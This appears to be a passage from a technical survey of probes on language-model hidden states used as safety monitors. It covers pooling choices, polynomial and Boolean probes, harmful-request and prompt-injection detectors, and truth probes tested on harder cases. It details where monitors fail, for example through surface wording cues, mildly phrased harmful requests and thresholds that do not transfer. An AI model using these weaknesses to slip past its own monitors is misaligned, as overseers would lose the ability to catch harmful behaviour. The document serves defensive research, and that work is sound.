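A held-out positive copy whose negative twin is in the training data gets the same score with the signs reversed. Negatives therefore score higher than positives when |t|²/n is larger than |d|²/2. With n = 560, t must be more than about 17 times as long as d, which is plausible when rewriting changes a few words out of 400. If passages were assigned to the fifths at random, about 80% would have their twin in the training data.

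This hypothesis would explain the scores, and keeping both copies of a passage in the same fifth would test it. Until someone runs that test, the results for these five properties are little evidence about whether the hidden states encode them. Wu and Wei's formula predicts better-than-chance results on similar pairs for models of this size with about as many labels, which is some reason to think the hidden states do encode them.

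### The two-layer network

Agarwal trained a two-layer neural network on the averaged hidden states to check whether linear probes were missing information. The network did worse than the linear probe on all five of the hardest properties, by 0.008 to 0.18. The paper concludes that the network overfitted and that the averaged hidden states don't contain the information.

The largest drop, 0.18, takes a score from about 0.4 to a little over 0.2. This suggests a cause other than overfitting to random noise, which should still leave a network scoring about 0.5 on new examples. A network that memorises passages and is then tested on their twins would score far below 0.5, and it would also do worse than a linear probe because it can memorise more. The comparison shows that this network did not improve scores on the hard properties, but it cannot show that no probe would.

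*PoolBench* also contradicts itself in reporting this comparison. It defines a property as non-linear if the network beats the linear probe by at least 0.03. It lists six properties as non-linear on Llama and Gemma, including legal formality and negation density, but those two are also among the five on which the network supposedly did worse. The lists would be consistent if the software had ignored the sign of the difference, but then being on the first list would not mean that the network helped. The appendix does not resolve this, and it also conflicts with the main text on Mistral-7B, for which one lists five non-linear properties and the other lists none.

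The other four properties on the non-linear list are frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference, all from the middle group. If the definition was applied as written, the network gained at least 0.03 on each of them. The paper gives only one figure with its sign, a gain of 0.027 for film-review sentiment on Mistral-7B. So the more complex probe may have helped with these four properties, but a linear probe could already detect them fairly well.

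### How much pooling mattered

Averaged over all properties and models, the best pooling rule had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.770 for a plain average over all tokens, 0.764 for the last token, and 0.748 for the largest value of each coordinate. These differences are small, but those for individual properties on Llama-3.1-8B are much larger.

| Property | Last token | Average of last four | Average of all | "Hierarchical" average |
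|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.934 | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Conditionality | 0.693 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 0.492 |
| Hedging | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.417 | 0.441 |

Probing the last token works well for film reviews, perhaps because reviewers often end with a verdict. For conditionality, the probe works only with some choices of tokens. The reason is unclear, but rewriting may have left a trace near the end of the passages.

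*PoolBench* recommends the hierarchical average, which came first overall. It reports that this rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for every model and every property in the middle group. The table contradicts this claim too. On Llama, the hierarchical average beat the last token by only 0.007 on frustration, and it scored 0.037 lower on film reviews and 0.200 lower on conditionality.

A bigger problem is that the winning rule, as defined, is almost the same as averaging all the tokens at once. It divides the passage into four equal chunks, averages the hidden states in each, and then averages the four results. With 400 tokens, the two methods are identical. When the length is not divisible by four, the last chunk is slightly shorter, but in a passage of 300 to 500 tokens no token's weight changes by more than about 3%. Such a small change can hardly raise the AUROC for conditionality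 from 0.416 to 0.492. The code probably does something other than what the paper describes, so it would be unwise to choose a pooling rule based on this ranking. The more general finding that the best choice of tokens depends on the property still holds, so it is worth comparing two or three choices on one's own data.

### A rule that no linear probe can express

A linear probe fails on some properties however good the data and the pooling are. Suppose an operator wants an alarm when an AI agent either deletes a file without being asked or ignores a request to delete one. Let x₁ be 1 if the user asked for the deletion and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the agent deleted the file and 0 otherwise. The monitor should raise the alarm when exactly one of the two is 1.

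A linear probe with a threshold of 0 would have to satisfy four conditions:

- b < 0, for no request and no deletion
- w₁ + b > 0, for a request without a deletion
- w₂ + b > 0, for a deletion without a request
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for both

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no line separates the alarms from the rest. If all four cases are equally common, a linear probe can classify three of them correctly, but its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Both classes have the mean (½, ½), and as noted earlier, a linear probe does no better than chance when the class means coincide.

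One extra term solves the problem. The score

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is 0 when both features are absent, 1 when exactly one is present and 0 when both are, so a threshold of ½ classifies all four cases correctly. The product lets the effect of one feature depend on the other.

A language model may already have done this multiplication in an earlier layer and encoded "the agent did not do as asked" as a separate direction. In that case a linear probe is enough. An interaction term helps only if the model encodes the factors but has not combined them.

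### Adding interaction terms one order at a time

Oldfield and colleagues built a probe, called a truncated polynomial classifier, that adds products of hidden-state coordinates to an ordinary linear probe and computes them only when needed. Its first-order score is the linear probe's w·h + b, where h is the average hidden state of the prompt. The second order adds a weighted sum of the products of all pairs of coordinates, h_i h_j, the third adds products of three coordinates, and so on up to the fifth order.

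Giving each product its own weight would be impractical. The hidden states of Gemma-3-27B, one of their four models, have 5,376 coordinates, so the second order alone would need about 29 million weights and the third about 155 billion. The researchers instead write the term of order k as

Σ_r λ_r (u_r·h)^k

where r runs from 1 to 64. Each u_r is a learned direction and λ_r is its weight. The probe measures how far the hidden state extends along each direction, raises the result to the power k and adds up the weighted results. This takes 344,128 parameters per order.

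Two directions are enough for the exactly-one example. Since

−2x₁x₂ = −½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with weights −½ and ½, give the missing product.

Oldfield and colleagues first train a normal logistic regression. They then freeze its weights, train the second-order term to improve on its predictions, freeze that term, and continue with the third. Each partial sum is therefore a working classifier. When they trained all the orders together, the full polynomial worked but the partial sums were unreliable.

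This lets the monitor stop early on clear inputs. After each order, it converts the score so far into a probability and stops if that probability is outside a chosen range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose a prompt has a first-order score of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The monitor then adds the second-order term, −3, which lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The third-order term, −1.5, lowers the probability to 0.08, so the monitor stops and classifies the prompt as harmless. If the first-order score had been 5, the monitor would have stopped at once, even if the linear probe was wrong about the prompt.

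With a suitable range, this procedure performed about as well as computing all five orders for every prompt, and on average it used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the full fifth-order version on WildGuardMix, the training dataset of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | Linear, held-back fifth | Polynomial, held-back fifth | Linear, separate test set | Polynomial, separate test set |
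|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe every time, but by at most 1.4 points on the separate test set. For Qwen3-30B, its lead was nearly two points on held-out prompts from the training collection but almost disappeared on the test set. Both probes' scores dropped by about the same amount between the two sets.

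Part of the gain also depends on the choice of layer. The table compares the probes on Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16, the better of the two layers in the main experiment. In a wider search over six layers, both probes had their best validation scores at layer 12. The linear probe scored 84.6 on the test set at that layer, and the polynomial probe scored 84.8. Trying more layers therefore helped the linear probe about as much as adding the higher-order terms did at layer 16.

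The gains were larger on some kinds of harm than they were overall. On Gemma-3-27B, the full polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. Whether a request for personal details is harmful may depend on a combination of things, such as who the person is and what the user wants to do, so interactions could plausibly matter here. Oldfield and colleagues did not test that explanation.

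The polynomial also made a useful gain on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, it lowered the false positive rate from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised recall from 79% to 82%. More than half of its alarms were still false according to the dataset's labels.

All these probes had plenty of training data. Oldfield and colleagues expect that the polynomial would need stronger penalties to avoid overfitting if data were scarce. Even with plenty of data, adding terms did not always improve scores, which sometimes fell from one order to the next and levelled off when the researchers extended the polynomial to order ten.

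### Boolean rules over a few features

Logical rules can also capture interactions. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, built probes from rules such as "A or B, and not C", where each letter stands for a latent of a sparse autoencoder. The rules can include "exactly one of", which a linear probe cannot express.

They first turned each latent into three yes-or-no features, which recorded whether it was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. With 16,384 latents for each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, this gave about two million features. They kept the features whose frequency differed most between positive and negative examples, then searched for rules combining them with at most five logical operations.

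On 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the best method of constructing rules averaged 80.5% accuracy with 3.8 latents per rule, few enough to make the rules easy to read. A linear probe on all the latents of one layer reached 81.7%, and the best ordinary probe on hidden states reached 83.8%. One rule for sorting support tickets into IT and human resources joined two latents with "or" and was almost 11 points more accurate than the linear probe on latents.

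These comparisons give the Boolean rules an advantage, because the rules could use every token and layer while the other probes had only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David gave them only the same information, the rules' accuracy fell to 74.0%. They also trained logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks on the latents that the rules had selected, and these scored between 80.4% and 80.6%, the same as the rules. Logistic regression cannot express "exactly one of", so that ability made no measurable difference on these tasks. The improvement came from access to more layers and tokens.

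The rules beat the linear probe on latents by 2.6 points across 13 tasks where the presence of certain content settles the answer, such as detecting spam or clickbait. They were 5.6 points worse than the probe across 11 tasks that require relating one sentence or idea to another, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The rules can only combine the latents they have selected, and the presence of particular concepts does not make two sentences paraphrases.

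The main advantage of the Boolean rules is speed. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of them at once, some synthetic, alongside Gemma-2-9B on a single GPU, and the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput (the amount of text it processes per second). It kept 66% to 81% with 1,000 small neural networks or sparse-autoencoder probes that also used every layer and token. However, it kept 95% to 96% with 1,000 logistic regressions that, like the rules, processed each layer's hidden states as they arrived. Simple probes are therefore also fast enough if the software is well designed, though the logistic regressions' weights took up about ten times as much memory as the rules' weights.

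### When the information is missing

Spanioli and David describe a case that no classifier can solve. Two prompts with opposite labels produced the features 01010011 and 01010000, which both become 0101 when only the first four are kept. A classifier given only those four features must give both prompts the same label, so it gets one wrong. In a dataset of sad tweets, 95% of examples had such a collision with eight features, compared with 0.2% with 128.

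Pooling can cause the same kind of loss. Suppose a monitor should respond when two features occur at the same token. One text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the first should trigger an alarm, but both average to (½, ½), so no polynomial or neural network applied to the average can separate them. A linear probe applied to each token can separate the texts. With the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, the highest-scoring token has 0.5 in the first text and −0.5 in the second.

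Real hidden states rarely coincide exactly, but a few relevant tokens in a long passage can change the average so little that the two classes overlap almost completely. None of *PoolBench*'s rules scores each token separately before pooling. Its hard properties might therefore be undetectable by any probe on those pooled vectors but still detectable from the hidden states of individual tokens.

This suggests comparing a few layers and ways of pooling first when a linear probe does poorly. That takes little compute and can recover information missing from the original vectors, which a more complex probe trained on them could not use. A polynomial or a small neural network is worth adding if there are many labelled examples and it improves results on data from a different source, since gains on familiar data may not carry over. If both kinds of probe fail on the same vectors, the problem is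 more likely to be the vectors, the number of labels or the labels themselves.

Disputed labels are the one obstacle here that better vectors cannot remove. Oldfield and colleagues looked at prompts that are labeled harmless in ToxicChat but that their probes flagged. One was a request for bikini wallpapers, and another was a request for a profane paragraph on why drinking and smoking before skydiving is a bad idea. The polynomial and a neural network both flagged these, which the researchers thought was reasonable given the training data. ToxicChat and the training dataset have different standards for what counts as harmful.

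## Prompts that sound harmful but are not, and harmful prompts that sound mild

Probes trained to detect harmful requests often flag harmless prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to stop a computer program. Other requests are more debatable, such as asking a chatbot for bikini wallpapers.

The probe may detect only vocabulary, so that "kill" raises the score whatever comes next. A word-counting program could then do the same job. Alternatively, the probe may detect harm imperfectly and also respond to how harmful a prompt sounds. In that case, better training data might remove much of the response to how a prompt sounds while preserving the probe's ability to detect harm.

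### Word counts do nearly as well on standard datasets

The strongest evidence for the vocabulary reading comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected seven sets of malicious prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and four sets of harmless ones. Two of the harmless sets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain ordinary instructions, and the other two contain factual questions. The researchers paired a malicious set with a harmless one, recorded the final-layer hidden state of each prompt's last token, and trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, for every pairing and model.

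They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on the same prompts. This old method counts words or short word sequences and treats each as independent evidence. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A probe's near-perfect score on these datasets is therefore no evidence that it relied on more than words, though it may have.

The probes were far less accurate on datasets they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two malicious sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives some of their accuracies as the share of prompts flagged, which should be low for Dolly and high for the other two.

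| Model and malicious training set | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

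A badly placed threshold alone could explain low recall, but not the third row, where the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones. A plausible cause is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would score well in training, flag some of Dolly's questions and miss nearly every harmful command.

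To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o paraphrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes the Python question. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness. They found similar failures when they used hidden states from the first and middle layers, and when they replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network.

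### What these tests leave open

There is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing. It is less clear whether probes in general must do so, because the training data here, as with the separate sources in *PoolBench*, contained no harmless requests written in the style of the malicious set. Training therefore never penalised a probe for flagging such a request.

When Wang and colleagues prompted three language models to classify the requests, the models did much better than the probes, with 96.5% to 100% accuracy on each of four datasets. This suggests that the models compute useful information about harm that the probes missed. But it is only weak evidence that the models make subtle distinctions about harm, because word counts also separate these datasets well.

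Training on more sources seems to reduce the problem but does not remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of prompt attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. It compared ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with a stricter test that leaves one whole dataset out of training. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.165 higher, depending on the language model. A classifier could also identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so a probe could easily learn to recognize the source instead of the harm.

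### The same alarming words in both classes

To separate the two readings, a test needs harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words. XSTest's 250 safe prompts use such words innocently, and most of its 200 unsafe prompts reuse them in harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos trained his probes on these 450 prompts. When he set aside a prompt type for testing, he set aside both its safe and unsafe versions, so the leak between rewritten copies suspected in *PoolBench* could not occur here.

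Tsatsos also trained text-only baselines on the same prompts. Each is a logistic regression like the probe, but its inputs are counts of words or character sequences, with less weight on those that appear in most prompts. Counting single words gave an AUROC of 0.68, and counting sequences of three to five characters gave 0.73. Prompt length gave 0.51, which is about chance. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, and on average they beat the best baseline by at least 0.15 for every model.

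A probe that only detected vocabulary should have scored about as well as the baselines, so this result is the clearest support for the second reading. The language model's hidden state at the end of the question can reflect that the thing to be killed is a process, and the probe can use this even when its training data included no prompts of that type.

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, plus 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged at the default threshold.

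| Model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Harmless but alarming flagged | Ordinary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.73 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

The probes easily separated toxic prompts from ordinary instructions, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. This comparison mostly tests whether the probe recognises a sensitive topic. The OR-Bench column is a harder test because both its classes concern sensitive topics but only one is harmful. There the probe's advantage over text shrank to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is within the statistical uncertainty, but was still 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B.

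Much of what the probes had learned from XSTest was therefore specific to how XSTest was built. The table also shows the mixture that the second reading predicts. The probes flagged harmless but alarming prompts at least about ten times as often as ordinary ones, and toxic prompts more often still.

The mixture is a serious problem for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. The Gaussian formula introduced earlier fits these rates well. It implies that a threshold flagging only 1% of the harmless but alarming prompts would catch about 4% of the toxic ones with the Llama-3.1-8B probe and about 18% with the Qwen2.5-32B probe. This is close to a worst case, since few services receive only such prompts. Some of the labels are also open to dispute.

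### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which received lower scores. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of those toxic prompts, so the 90% threshold must have been well above zero. This is odd because, with an AUROC near 0.9 and scores that follow bell curves, a threshold midway between the classes catches about 82% of positives, and it has to be lowered to catch 90%.

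The likely explanation is that Tsatsos set the threshold using the same prompts he had trained the probe on. With 450 examples and at least 3,584 weights, logistic regression can separate the training prompts completely and push their scores far from zero. New prompts get less extreme scores, even when they come from the same source. If this is right, the drop from 90% to 19–34% comes from both overfitting and a real difference between the datasets, and setting the threshold on fresh XSTest prompts would remove the part due to overfitting.

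A threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same but the language model changes. Tsatsos applied the same probes to versions of the four models that DeepSeek had trained further on another model's written reasoning. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, so the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. But the share of harmless prompts that sound harmful flagged at the default threshold rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. An operator who checked only AUROC after updating the model would miss the extra false alarms.

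### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured the mixture more directly. He had language models write 450 pairs of requests and reviewed each pair himself. The requests in each pair share a topic and similar phrasing, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software rather than deploying it. He trained difference-of-means probes on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then applied them unchanged to the pairs.

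The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad data, which contrasted other AdvBench prompts with the safe prompts from XSTest. Text-only classifiers also reached 0.98 to 0.99, so wording alone was again enough to score well. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the text-only classifiers fell to 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance.

Within a pair, though, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of cases. The AUROC can still be much lower, because it compares each harmful request with every harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 5, 3 and 1, and their harmless partners score 4, 2 and 0. Every harmful request scores higher than its partner, but only six of the nine possible comparisons are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.67. A threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones.

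We can estimate how much of the score comes from the topic. Write it as

s = a·y + t + e

where y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, t is the part that both requests in a pair share, and e is noise. If t and e follow bell curves with spreads σ_t and σ_e, then

share of pairs ranked correctly = Φ(a/(√2·σ_e))

AUROC ≈ Φ(a/√(2(σ_t² + σ_e²)))

because t cancels within a pair but not between pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two rates are 0.829 and 0.701, which puts the share of the variance due to t at about 69%. For Qwen2.5-32B, they are 0.929 and 0.860, and the share is about 46%. So among requests with the same label, roughly half to two thirds of the variation in the score comes from what the paired requests have in common, such as how dangerous their topic sounds.

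Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of harmful AdvBench prompts that had not been used to fit the probe's weights. On the 70 pairs, these thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. He also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same data and set their thresholds by the same rule. These classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

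Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. When Schwarz chose thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 23% to 33% for the original probes.

These results fit the second reading better than the first, because text-only classifiers trained on the same data ranked the pairs much less accurately. However, when Schwarz trained on the pairs themselves, a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.955 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.98 or more for probes on three of the models. The harmful and harmless requests evidently differ in wording, perhaps because legitimate requests tend to mention a legitimate purpose. A probe trained on such pairs could therefore do well by learning a different set of verbal cues.

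### A stronger text-only baseline

Word counts are a weak baseline because they capture little of a sentence's meaning. A stronger baseline is a sentence embedding, a vector that a separate, usually much smaller model computes to represent the meaning of a text.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested a different property, training probes to predict three labels that describe the capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a classifier on sentence embeddings and 39% for one on word counts.

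For harm, the advantage is much smaller. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models on 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. They compared each monitor with the simplest alternative, letting the model refuse harmful requests itself. A monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so they set each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

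| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

All but the last two methods were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, and the probes used the last token of the user's request. The linear probe did better than word counts but only as well as the embeddings and the model's own refusals. So it detected more than vocabulary, but little that an ordinary text model would miss. The probe may still need less compute, because the model already produces the hidden states, while an embedding requires a second model.

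The choice of threshold could have hidden these failures. On familiar prompts, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the linear probe flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. In two of the three harmful categories, the probe then flagged more than 70% of the prompts that the model had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts.

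The researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. The models' true result is therefore probably better than 32%, which makes the probe compare even less favourably with them.

### What more labels change

The direction the probe learned depended strongly on the number of labeled examples. With 100 examples per class, the weights were about 13° from the difference between the class means (cosine 0.975). With 2,000 per class, the angle was about 71° (cosine 0.32).

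The difference of means captures every difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one, including alarming topics. With more labels, logistic regression can reduce the weight of directions that vary for unrelated reasons, as the factor Σ⁻¹ does in the Gaussian case. A low cosine between the two directions would not be enough to show this, because noise also turns the learned weights away from the mean difference. But the learned direction ranked the reworded prompts better than the difference of means at the same layer, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.74.

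More labeled examples did not improve detection at every threshold. At the matched false alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 26% with 100 examples per class to 37% with 500, then fell to 32% with 2,000.

The extra training data also moved some errors from one kind of prompt to another. One part of the test set contains ordinary instructions with a word or two made alarming, such as a request for synonyms "that I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph". With the threshold set on these prompts alone, the probe trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model refused. A neural network on sentence embeddings gained only three points from the same examples, so here the hidden states did provide something the embeddings did not. However, at that threshold the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of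 a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules), while the models refused only 4% of them.

Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It detected 44% of harmful prompts when applied at the last token before the reply, compared with 23% at the end of the user's request. But at the later position, its score closely followed whether the monitored model was about to refuse, so the monitor is a poor independent check on the model's decision there.

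### Mild wording, and training on look-alikes

Probes can also miss harmful requests phrased in mild language. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that at a 1% false positive rate, a linear probe flagged 94% of bluntly worded harmful requests but only 43% of indirectly worded ones. Text classifiers also did worse on the indirect requests. Both readings predict this drop, since mild wording removes both the alarming vocabulary and the appearance of harm. For a cascade, the text classifiers' weakness is more worrying than the probe's, because a second stage may miss many of the same requests as the first.

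Changing the training data reduces false alarms on harmless look-alikes more effectively. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for instructions planted in the text that an AI agent reads. In the standard evaluation, position in the conversation and text length alone, without hidden states, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an attack.

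Kale and Vishwanath then added such texts to the training data, along with copies of the attacked conversations without the attack, without changing the probe's design. In applications the probe had seen in training, false alarms on the look-alikes fell to between 3% and 16% across six models. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and how the threshold was set. The same examples also improved a text-only filter.

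## Truth and deception probes trained on simple cases and tested on harder ones

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data works because people can label them. A probe that detects falsehoods is most needed on questions that people cannot check or lies that nobody has caught, and labels for these may be missing. Developers therefore train on simple cases and hope that the probe also works on harder ones.

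A case can be hard because the question is more difficult than those in training, because the lie is of a different kind, or because people disagree about whether it is a lie, as with role-play. Probes are fairly accurate on more difficult questions, provided the language model can answer them correctly, but they perform poorly on new kinds of deception. When people disagree about the label, it is often unclear whether the probe is wrong to flag a case.

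### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, directly tested transfer to harder questions. They fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Every prompt mentioned either Alice or Bob, and the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and to make a systematic mistake for Bob. For addition problems, Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

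On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could track either. The two often differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probe there shows which one it tracks.

Mallen and colleagues labelled the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. They ranked arithmetic problems by the smaller number, and questions about cities by population, since models know less about small places. They ranked reviews, science questions and pairs of sentences by the average error of Pythia, a family of older models. These rankings are rough, because city population did not predict how well the fine-tuned models did on one of the datasets, and ranking by error may put mislabelled examples in the hard group.

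The best probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs. The researchers appended "True" to a question and recorded the hidden state at that word, did the same with "False", and fitted the probe to the two vectors joined end to end. Probes on late layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give, so the researchers used the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. For example, if guessing scored 0.50 and the best layer scored 0.90 on familiar questions, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

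Trained only on Alice's easy questions, this probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. For comparison, a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions, and one trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 when judged against the truth. The share of the gap recovered is

(AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor) = (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53)

or about three quarters. Mallen and colleagues give 75%. Without the restriction to easy training questions and hard test questions, the same method recovered 89%, so difficulty had a moderate cost.

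The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The last column below converts the recovered share back into an AUROC.

| Task | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.93 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 |
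| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.57 |

A probe can recover a large share of the gap and still perform poorly. On squaring, the probe recovered 75% of the gap but scored only 0.68, because the floor was far below chance. On addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113), even the ceiling was 0.60, so the models probably did not know the answers and no probe could have done much better. Subtraction is a clearer failure of the probe, since the ceiling was 0.90. The simpler difference-of-means probe recovered 69% of the gap there, which implies an AUROC of about 0.74. Logistic regression may have relied on cues that work only for small numbers.

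*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. The four supervised probes averaged 0.72 to 0.78 on Bob's hard questions. On hard addition problems, Mamba's own answers for Bob had an AUROC of 0.31 against the truth, while a logistic regression probe on the last token reached 0.72, so the probe was not simply reproducing Mamba's output. On squaring problems, the supervised probes scored only about 0.5, although Mamba's answers for Alice scored 0.77.

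The same four methods averaged 0.66 to 0.75 on a transformer of similar size, using the appendix figure of 0.71 for contrast pairs. The main results list 0.52 for contrast pairs, which is probably a copying error because it is the same as the appendix's entry for squaring alone.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without any examples of them. They recorded each layer's probe scores on Alice's easy questions, fitted a Gaussian distribution to them and flagged prompts whose scores were far from its centre. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Paulo and colleagues got at most 0.82 on Mamba. This method needs no labelled lies, but it cannot distinguish false answers from ones that are only unusual.

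### Questions that take several steps

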